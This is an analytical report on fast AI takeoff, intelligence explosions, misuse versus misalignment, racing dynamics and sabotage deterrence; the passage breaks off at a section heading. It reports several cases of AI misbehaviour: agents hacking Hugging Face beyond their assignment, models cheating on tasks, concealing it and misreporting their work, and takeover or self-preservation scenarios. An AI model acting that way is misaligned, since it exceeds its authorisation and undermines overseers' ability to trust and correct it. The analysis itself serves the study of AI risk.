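# Fast AI takeoff and the danger of a superintelligence that no hostile state controls

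## The argument in outline and its terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. None exists. Some researchers argue that AI could go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in a short time, and that the resulting system would endanger everyone, including its makers, even if no hostile government ever controlled it. The idea is decades old and no longer confined to philosophers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) urge governments to prepare for such an acceleration and for the loss of control it might bring. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural-network research, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

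The argument has four premises:

1. Speed: AI progress could become very fast, with years of advances arriving in months or less.
2. Lead: one system could then end up far ahead of all others.
3. Aims: that system might pursue aims that nobody gave it.
4. Victory: it could prevail over everyone who tried to stop it.

All four assume that people will build AI of roughly human ability. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, respondents gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite that survey in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and add that estimates have shortened quickly since, and that many people now expect such AI within a decade.

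### Where the argument comes from

Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, places the remark near the start of a timeline of such ideas. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, supplied the mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought this might end in Utopia or in "the extermination of the human race", so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

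Later writers mostly quote a passage from Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (some bibliographies date it 1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker James Barrat complains that people usually leave out this condition when they quote the passage (*Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*).

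Good argues mainly that progress would be fast, and even that argument has a gap. A machine that can design a better machine might need ten years to do it, or might find each improvement harder than the last, which is why later researchers have turned to growth models. Good's condition that the machine be docile concerns its aims, but in this passage he makes no claim about rival machines and doesn't explain how an undocile one would win. He opened the paper by writing that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine, but by 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good wrote that he suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines' takeover.

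The philosopher Nick Bostrom filled in most of what was missing in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom did not set out his case as a numbered argument, so his readers have done it for him. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a hostile but careful essay of 2018, extracts four steps about AI:

- People will probably develop superintelligence within decades or centuries.
- Some superintelligent agent will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no power or combination of powers on Earth could stop it.
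- That agent will probably take most of the resources of the reachable universe.
- It will probably put them to uses that conflict with human values.

Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, formally reconstructs the argument for a slightly different thesis, that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. Both versions are stronger than a warning requires. A danger to people on Earth does not depend on what happens to distant galaxies, and a risk can deserve attention well before it becomes the likely outcome. The four premises at the start of this section are weaker than Bostrom's and so easier to defend, but they support only a claim about what could happen.

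### The terms

Writers on the subject often place artificial general intelligence, or AGI, one step before superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues describe AGI as able to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and say a superintelligence might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice.

The 2018 critique disputes the notion of intelligence behind such comparisons. It finds that Bostrom's book uses the word in three senses, as the ability to do the many cognitive tasks that humans can do, as a single measurable quantity rather like IQ, and as skill at prediction and planning. Runaway self-improvement seems to require the second sense, since something has to grow in proportion to its own size. A dangerous range of skills, from hacking to persuasion, requires the first. Absurd or inhuman goals look most plausible in a mind skilled only at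 prediction and planning, because a mind with the full range of human abilities could also reflect on its goals and drop them. The critique concludes that no single sense makes all three likely together.

The objection works against anyone who assumes that intelligence spreads by itself from one skill to the next. It is weaker if the definition refers to work done. A claim about takeoff speed is then a claim about one skill, AI research, and whether other skills improve with it is an empirical question. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in mathematics and computer hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time. As for reflection on goals, Rendall and colleagues answer that an AI might recognise moral truths, if there are any, and still not act on them.

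Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. A takeoff is fast if it is too short for institutions to respond while it happens, and authors differ on how short that is. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is motivated by the fear that AI-run research could yield substantially superhuman AI "in months or a few years". The proposed cause of a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of advances fit into months or less.

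Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI pursues and what its developers or users want. "Pursues" describes behaviour here, as when a chess program pursues checkmate without longing for it. Rendall and colleagues stress that a dangerous AI would need neither consciousness nor ill will. They worry mainly about an AI that harms people as a by-product of pursuing its goals, for instance by using up resources that people need. A hostile AI is one that works against people's interests in pursuit of its own aims, whether or not it feels anything.

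Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, confine or shut down an AI. Takeover means that an AI, or several acting together, gains lasting power over humanity's future. Loss of control can happen without takeover. A program that has copied itself onto servers nobody can trace is out of control, but it may hold no more power than a computer virus that is hard to remove. Chan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which networks of AI systems persist outside their operators' infrastructure, as a loss of control that might or might not lead to catastrophe.

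Takeover is also distinct from extinction. At the extreme, Chan and colleagues write of the "marginalization or extinction" of humanity, and marginalization would leave people alive, perhaps in comfort, but with no say in what happens next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes extinction from the collapse of civilisation. Extinction through AI does not require a takeover either. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort events that kill all or almost all people by who intended the killing, which could be humans (a state, an institution or an individual), the AI itself, or nobody.

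### What "a single AI system" means

"Single system" means one set of trained weights, however many copies are running, rather than one computer in one building. Weights are the very large set of numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Because the weights are stored as a file, a developer can load them onto many groups of chips at once, and each running copy then works on its own task with its own information. A single system can therefore do the work of an enormous workforce.

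Chan and colleagues estimate how much research AI could do with existing computing power. OpenAI alone has enough to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word). On AI research tasks with runs of up to eight hours, models produced about 5 × 10<sup>5</sup> tokens on average. Dividing the first number by the second gives the daily work of about twenty million researchers. The estimate could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction, so the range is two million to two hundred million. It assumes a model that is as good as an expert researcher and needs no more computing power than present models, and nobody has built one. The head count may also mislead because, as Chan and colleagues concede, a vast number of mediocre researchers may not match one genius.

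*Superintelligence 5*, a summary of a chapter by Bostrom, distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence: an AI that thinks faster than people, one that thinks better, and a collective made of many smaller intellects. The collective kind does best at work that divides into parts. Millions of copies of an AI, none of them wiser than a good scientist, might qualify as a collective superintelligence.

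The copies may not act as one. They share weights and therefore tendencies, but they see different things and have different jobs. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, set to work in isolation from one another, coordinated over a makeshift message board. This shows that separately running agents can coordinate without instructions, though a few days of joint action is weak evidence that millions of copies would keep acting together through a long conflict. The weights would also change during a takeoff as each generation helped to build the next, so "one system" would then mean a line of successors. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could "poison" the development of later models, which is one way an unwanted aim could survive the change.

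### Which conclusion needs which premises

The full conclusion is that a single AI could take power without being ordered to, before anyone managed to respond. It depends on four claims, about speed, lead, aims and victory. If each has an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is one in sixteen, or about 6 percent. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a person can find every step plausible and still think the outcome unlikely, and why an outcome that unlikely may still be worrying.

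Other conclusions need fewer premises. If the premise about aims is false and the leading system does as its owners say, speed and lead still create a danger, because the company or government in charge could dominate everyone else. Chan and colleagues consider a state that turns a modest military lead into a decisive one in this way. If instead the premise about victory is false, a misaligned AI can cause accidents, perhaps very bad ones, but it cannot take over.

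A slow takeoff mostly weakens the premise about lead. If reaching superintelligence takes ten or twenty years, competitors have time to copy methods, hire away staff or steal the weights, so the result is more likely to be several comparable systems than one dominant one. A slow takeoff doesn't affect the premise about aims, because training can instil the wrong goal at any pace. Several developers using similar methods could each end up with a misaligned system, and those systems might take over together. The slower pace also gives people time to notice faults, repair them and build defences. This makes a takeover harder and so lowers the risk, but AI systems could still have the wrong goals.

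Public arguments for the danger do not always depend on a fast takeoff. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the reasoning of speakers in the AI-risk debate into chains of steps. One pessimistic chain, which appeared 14 times among 12 speakers, runs from very capable AI with misaligned goals, through sub-goals such as self-preservation and gathering resources, to the displacement of humanity. It requires neither a fast takeoff nor a single winner. Another, which appeared 6 times among 4 speakers, begins with AI that quickly passes human level and depends more on the gap in intelligence than on any particular aim. Refuting fast takeoff would therefore not refute the more common of these two arguments. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could threaten human survival without being superintelligent or even human-level.

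It is also uncertain whether an AI with misaligned aims would take over. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend the argument that a misaligned AGI would have strong reasons to disempower humanity, since power helps with almost any goal. They answer the two objections they find strongest, but claim only that the argument is credible on current research, not that it has been established. Extinction would also require the AI to use its power in a way that kills everyone.

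### Where AI stands in late 2026

No present system is a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, call it "only a theoretical possibility", though they note that a few people believe AGI has already arrived. Progress towards it is easiest to see in the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems could do AI research tasks of a few seconds in 2023 and of hours to days by September 2026. By the measure of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, task length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that pace held, models would handle tasks of several months by mid-2028, though Chan and colleagues call this extrapolation tentative. Current systems still disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their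 work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that the company's experienced researchers can solve. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

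## Misuse by a hostile government and danger from the AI itself

A superintelligence could endanger people because someone orders it to, or because it acts dangerously regardless of its orders. Public debate often treats these dangers as one, especially when the Chinese government is the one giving the orders. They need different remedies, because keeping an AI away from hostile actors doesn't help if it would also attack its rightful owner.

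### A test for telling them apart

A danger from an AI is misuse if it would disappear were the AI's controller replaced by a well-meaning one who was no more skilled and faced the same rivals. A dictator who has an obedient AI hunt down dissidents is misusing it, because a decent ruler with the same AI would not give the order. If the danger would remain after the replacement, it has some other source. For example, an AI that gathers power for its own ends threatens a kind owner as much as a cruel one.

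Even if no hostile state controls a superintelligence, the danger need not come from the AI itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that policy analysts sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents, where an accident is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways. They thought these categories left out some risks, and gave the First World War as an example. On one account of its origins, which historians still dispute, interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to spread the war. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such risks structural, meaning that changing any one party's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same.

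A further substitution separates structural risk from danger that comes from the AI. It keeps the well-meaning controller but replaces the AI with one that does exactly what this controller wants. If the danger disappears, it came from the AI; otherwise the risk is structural, meaning that it comes from the situation everyone is in.

Some people object to calling a catastrophe an "accident" if the developer could have foreseen it. In the comments on the online forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader takes its author to mean that much of the risk comes from negligence, which is neither intended harm nor innocent mishap. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The substitution test avoids this dispute because it sorts dangers by source, not by blame. A negligent developer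 already means no harm, so better intentions alone would not make the AI safe.

### Hard cases

If a government steals the weights of a leading model and runs the model without being able to control it, the danger comes from the AI, though the hostile theft makes it look like misuse. A benevolent government already running the same model would be unable to control it either. That government might never have stolen the weights, but the theft explains only how and where the model came to run uncontrolled, not why it is dangerous. Such a theft is quite possible. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a five-level scale of computer security, on which a company at the top level could fend off a priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three.

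Suppose a government orders an AI to shut down an enemy's power grid, and the AI also shuts down the grids of neutral countries and ignores the command to stop. A well-meaning government would not have ordered the attack, so the damage to the enemy's grid is misuse. The rest of the harm comes from the AI itself, because a system that goes beyond a malicious order may also go beyond a harmless one. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test that OpenAI had set broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though the break-in was not part of the assignment.

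A person might also release an AI on purpose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario in which someone releases a capable system without safeguards and tells it to "survive and spread". It also mentions a real forerunner, ChaosGPT, an AI agent that someone instructed to cause harm but that achieved nothing. The scenario starts as misuse, because a better person would not have released the AI. After the release, even the person who released it can't recall it, so there is no controller left to replace. Misuse has then caused a loss of control, and precautions against both would have helped.

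A hidden loyalty makes it harder to say who controls an AI. A developer could train a model to secretly serve the company's chief executive and then sell it to an army. To the generals, the AI would look misaligned because it works against its users. But a better chief executive would remove the danger and better generals would not, so "controller" has to mean whoever the AI actually obeys, and the case is misuse. An investigator might not be able to tell a planted loyalty from an unwanted aim that arose on its own in training, so tests for hidden objectives would protect the army against both.

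*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) treats hidden loyalties as one of several ways in which a small group could seize a country. Its main argument does not depend on deception. People who plan a coup have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part, and AI that could do their work would remove this check. Such a coup would be misuse, but it need not involve a foreign enemy, since the plotters might be a country's own leaders or the managers of an AI company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments because of the data centres and models they control (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

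One reader who commented on the coups report thought that an attempted coup would also make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power, because the plotters would have to trust their AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use people to monitor it. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that evidence against a takeover by misaligned AI may make catastrophic misuse more likely, since an AI that reliably obeys is a better weapon.

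The last hard case is rivalry, in which two governments with decent aims each cut their safety work for fear that the other will finish first. A replacement for either government would face the same pressure, so the cause is structural. The harm, however, would come through the AI, because safety work matters most when a system might not do as its makers wish. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a small example of how competition affects engineering. An Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who might close their unit.

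Rivalry can do harm even if every AI is obedient. Hendrycks and colleagues describe companies and armies that hand one decision after another to AI because those that refuse fall behind. Each step saves time or money. Eventually people lack the skills to take the decisions back, and they would lose their livelihoods if they switched the systems off. This is the clearest case of purely structural harm, because neither a kinder manager nor a more obedient AI would prevent it.

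### Which danger deserves the worry

In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026) gives two reasons for his view. He believes an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival would also be intelligent enough to value humanity and would not set out to exterminate it. And if one did threaten people, they could fight back with other tools, including comparably powerful AIs on their side. He worries instead that some humans will send AI on destructive missions against others, which he considers far more likely.

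The first reason assumes that intelligence brings goodwill, which Franzen offers as a belief. Many intelligent people have not valued the lives of others. The second reason is stronger, but it requires the friendly AIs to stay friendly when another turns hostile. Amodei objects to the general idea of a balance of power among AIs because developers use similar training methods, which may fail in similar ways, and because many systems may derive from only a few base models.

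An essay in the Breakthrough Journal reaches a conclusion like Franzen's, but for different reasons. Its two authors, who have spent their careers criticising environmental predictions of catastrophe, see little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition. They argue that the agents in the Hugging Face case used tactics learned in training, where rewards for undetected cheating had reinforced both the cheating and the concealment. They also call misalignment an incoherent idea, because people apply the word both to a model that follows instructions to make a bioweapon and to one that hacks a website against instructions. They think the serious risk is that governments, non-state groups and criminals will do terrible damage with software that need not be autonomous or self-aware.

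Much of this is compatible with danger from the AI itself. The test for that danger is whether the harm would remain if the people in charge meant well, regardless of whether the machine has volition. Harm from a habit of cheating that training instilled unintentionally would remain. The essay's explanation of the Hugging Face case is a good account of how misalignment arises. The essay also has a point about the word "aligned", since a model can obey its user while defying its developer, and nobody can say whether it is aligned without saying with whom. This report counts the bioweapon as misuse and the unauthorised hacking as misalignment. The essay's factual objection is stronger. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards, because the well-known incidents happened in training or testing.

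Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold almost the opposite view. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that no developer could control a superintelligence built with present methods, because nobody knows how to give such a system the aims its makers intend. A democratic government that won the race would then have no control over what it had built, and its citizens would be no safer than those of the losing country. If this is right, the builder's nationality hardly matters unless developers learn to control such systems, in which case it matters a great deal.

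Amodei (2026) takes both dangers seriously and considers them separately in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January. He describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then imagines a country of 50 million such geniuses and asks what a national security adviser should fear. The country might have hostile aims of its own. If the geniuses instead followed instructions, as mercenaries do, terrorists might hire them, or a dictator or rogue company that owned the country might use it to dominate the world. He adds that even a peaceful country of geniuses could cause mass unemployment and destabilise the world through the speed of change.

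Amodei's two worries support different policies. Fear of authoritarian misuse is a reason to stay ahead, while fear of losing control of AI is a reason to go slowly. *2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026, calls an American and allied lead essential, on the ground that AI will soon let governments repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and could alter the balance of power. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei described how a lead might address both worries. A country two years ahead could spend six months on safety and still be first, while a country level with its rival could not. He therefore favours export controls, which widen the lead by holding the rival back, with no need to speed up at home.

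In January Amodei still thought it untenable to stop AI development or slow it substantially, since authoritarian countries would carry on alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, calls for slower progress. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because the Hugging Face agents had shown what a more capable swarm might do. He now thinks that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside the companies, followed by common limits among companies in democracies, and finally an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments that takes the difficulty of verification seriously. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Amodei says that the United States need not lose its lead through coordinated pacing.

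Amodei's critics object both to his stance on China and to his account of what AI might do. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* faults him for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which then arms itself. Beijing may see export controls as an attempt at domination and speed up the effort they are meant to slow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports export controls but doubts that an adversarial framing will lead to a good outcome. His larger complaint is that Amodei's January essay understates the danger from the AI itself. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a country of geniuses would improve AI and so would not stay at the level of geniuses, and that the point of no return would have passed by the time anyone had studied its effects over several years.

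### Racing to build it first

The US government has largely framed the development of advanced AI as a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind this view: that very powerful AI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it while others do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gains that advantage, and that some other nation is already racing or will be.

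The assumption about advantage contains a condition that is easy to miss, which is that the builder stays in control. The possible outcomes for two rivals, "we" and "they", are these:

| | The builder controls the AI | Nobody controls the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **We build first** | We could dominate them | The AI could take power from everyone |
| **They build first** | They could dominate us | The AI could take power from everyone |

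Who builds a superintelligence first matters only if the builder keeps control of it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose our own victory has a value of 1, life under the rival's domination 0.2, and loss of control 0. Let *p* be the chance that the builder keeps control, the same for both sides. The expected value to us is *p* if we build first and 0.2*p* if the rival does, so being first is worth 0.8*p*. If control is 90 percent likely, being first is worth 0.72, and a government might take great risks for that. If control is 5 percent likely, being first is worth 0.04.

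Haste also lowers *p*. Suppose that without a race each side has an even chance of being first, and *p* is 80 percent. The expected value to us is 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.48. If racing raises our chance of being first to 80 percent, the expected value becomes *p* × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2), or 0.84*p*, which is more than 0.48 only if *p* stays above about 57 percent. A race that cut the chance of control from 80 to 50 percent would leave us worse off, even though we would be more likely to be first.

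The threshold depends on how bad the rival's rule would be. Someone who thinks it worse than losing control to an AI might give it a value of −0.5, and racing would then be the better choice as long as *p* stayed above about 29 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control. For comparison, they cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who before the first atomic test set a limit of three in a million on the chance of igniting the atmosphere.

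Another possibility is that nobody builds superintelligence for now. If the present state of the world is worth 0.6, racing is better than waiting only when *p* is above about 71 percent. People who are nearly certain of control will therefore see delay as a waste, while those who think control very unlikely will see the race as pointless whoever wins.

The calculation uses the same *p* for both sides, and supporters of an American lead would object that their side is more careful. If our chance of keeping control were 80 percent and theirs 20 percent, our building first would be worth 0.8 and theirs only 0.04. That is a good reason to want the careful side ahead, unless it gets ahead by becoming less careful.

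Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the problem as a game. In their first version, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing therefore has a higher payoff whatever the rival does, although both countries would be better off if neither raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it explains why countries might race without wanting to. They then lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing adds risks of catastrophe, including nuclear war. They also lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. A large lead might be hard to build and keep, and an intelligence explosion fast enough to create one would also make loss of control more likely.

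With the new numbers, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. If the rival races, the country still does better by racing too, getting 1 instead of 0, so racing is never worse than restraint. The argument against racing therefore depends on keeping the rival from racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that restraint itself would help, by removing one of the rival's reasons to race, and that verified agreements with penalties for cheating could do more. They decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they think nobody is in that position.

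### What Chinese authorities have said

Chinese officials have discussed loss of control in some detail. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report of September 2026, traces the idea to a September 2024 safety framework overseen by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework did not rule out that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. An expanded version in September 2025 said that a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence might come before these steps, a scenario close to a fast takeoff. It also made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. A later commentary on the regulator's website interpreted the principle as covering threats to human survival.

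In May 2026 the regulator and other bodies issued guidelines that require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. In July President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

These statements are evidence against the idea that Chinese leaders have never considered losing control of AI or would dismiss it as an American worry. But a government can warn of a danger while building the dangerous thing, as American AI companies do, and China has not proposed the kind of independent monitors inside its companies that Amodei wants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found in 2025 that neither public rhetoric nor known investment showed China to be racing for AGI. That finding may be out of date because the field changes quickly, and such evidence would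 not reveal secret programmes.

Beijing also worries about a hostile state misusing powerful AI, but the state it has in mind is the United States. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Each rival therefore has reason to fear a superintelligence built by the other. If the other side controls it, that side may dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues build a theory of deterrence on this fear. They argue that, because both outcomes threaten a state's survival, states will sabotage a rival's project rather than wait to learn which one they will get. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the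 nuclear age.

The measures escalate. Spies first find out what a project is doing. Agents or hackers then secretly corrupt its training data or weights so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, a state might openly attack a data centre's cooling systems or the power plants that supply it, then strike the building with missiles and, in the extreme case, threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is nearly hopeless. No one can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and one deep underground could take three to five times as long to build, while saboteurs disrupted construction throughout. To keep the standoff stable, they propose that states announce how they would respond to particular acts, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections to prevent attacks on facilities that only run chatbot services.

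The threat of sabotage addresses both misuse and loss of control, because a state can make it without knowing whether its rival's AI would obey. The threat also gives a state that trusts its own engineers a reason to hold back, since its rival has no grounds to trust them. The authors expect that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would typically end in extreme escalation.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some merit in MAIM but also several ways it could fail. Rivals won't take the threat seriously unless they already believe that advanced AI is either extremely dangerous or decisive. If companies become very good at stopping hackers and saboteurs, states could only stop a rival's project with missiles, and a government that wrongly believed its rival's most advanced model was training in a certain building might start a war over it. A standoff might also encourage states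 to train AIs to prevail over powerful adversaries, which could make those AIs more likely to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine whether MAIM or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. They think the standoff would be temporary, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend it to last for decades. Algorithms and chips would keep improving until a dangerous system no longer needed a data centre large enough to find and destroy.

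## What counts as a fast takeoff

People who argue about whether an AI takeoff would be fast are often answering different questions. Some are asking how long it would take to get from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence. Others are asking whether progress would jump, so that a system far better than its predecessors appears with little warning. Still others are asking whether one project would pull away alone or the whole economy would speed up together. A takeoff could be fast in one of these senses and not in another. AI could pass through every intermediate stage and still reach superintelligence within a year, or it could make one large jump and then stall for a decade.

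### How long it lasts

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom measured takeoff from the arrival of human-level machine intelligence. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A takeoff of three weeks fits none of these categories. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, considers the scheme close to common usage. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and a slow one possible. Anyone who cares mainly about whether institutions can respond would draw the line elsewhere. If a legislature needs two years to pass a law, a six-month takeoff, which Bostrom would call moderate, is too fast for it.

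He based his expectation on a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If both double, its intelligence keeps growing at the same rate.

Bostrom expected the effort to grow in two stages. Human-level AI would first attract money and talent. Later the system would reach what he called crossover, when its own work contributes more to its improvement than people's work does. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to this chapter of the book, illustrates how far ordinary tools are from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent quicker to use, and its staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching. They save 0.05 percent of their time, so the next improvement arrives about 1.0005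 times as fast. This feedback is too small to notice, but it would matter if Google's products did most of the thinking at Google.

Bostrom also expected recalcitrance to stay level or fall once AI reached human level. For instance, a project could buy much more hardware, and an AI that read quickly could absorb the whole internet. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, from the same critical 2018 series as the essay discussed earlier, finds such arguments circular. It argues that how fast a finished AI can read has no bearing on how long researchers need to design it, and that a promising project would already be using all the hardware it could get. One member of the reading group asked why an AI would not have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Developers now train language models on internet text from the start, so most of the easy gains from reading it are used up before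 takeoff begins.

The ratio is compatible with almost any speed. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, wrote it as an equation and tried two assumptions. If a system's effort grows in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the ratio approaches a constant and intelligence grows linearly. Benthall thinks rising recalcitrance is plausible because a system would make the easy discoveries first. He adds that Bostrom gave no units for any of the three quantities. Without units, the ratio can help identify whether a disagreement is about effort or difficulty, but it can't be used to calculate how many days or years a takeoff would last.

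Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI making years of advances, at the earlier pace of progress, in months or less. Bostrom measures a takeoff from the arrival of human-level AI. An AI that was expert at AI research but mediocre at everything else could therefore set off an intelligence explosion before the point from which Bostrom measures.

### Whether progress jumps

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected output to double in eight years before it doubles in two. At 3 percent annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years, while doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. In Christiano's slow takeoff, AI therefore visibly transforms the world before the most extreme growth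 arrives.

Christiano expected this because it is usually easier to build a worse version of a thing, and a worse version of a very powerful AI would still have a large effect. Most inventions followed crude forerunners. He regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, but physics provided specific reasons for that jump, since nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones and a chain reaction requires a large minimum scale. The best comparable reason he found for AI was that the human brain is not hugely different from a chimpanzee's and yet supports science and industry. He considers the comparison weak because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers try to make each AI as useful as they can.

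A slow takeoff by this test could still feel abrupt. A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI can replace human labour completely and AI output triples every year. If human output is set at 100, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that year began, AI output was only about 1, so the total grew from about 101 to 200 over those four years, and any ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, although AI went from about 1 percent of the economy to half of it in four years. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the one-year doubling would come before any four-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast.

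*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes the use of "slow" for scenarios that may reach superintelligence sooner than the "fast" ones, since useful early systems would speed up AI development. It proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, which describe the shape of progress without specifying how long it takes.

Yudkowsky rejects the test for a different reason. The test counts a takeoff as slow only if businesses adopt AI widely enough to double world output, regulators let them, and several years pass before superintelligence appears. He thinks this combination is unlikely, and that growth could stay near 5 percent until the day a superintelligence kills everyone. Whether or not he is right that it would kill everyone, output is a late indicator, because a company can have a very capable system in its own data centre long before hospitals and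 factories change how they work. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* accordingly separates takeoff in AI capabilities from takeoff in AI's impact on the world.

### One project or the whole economy

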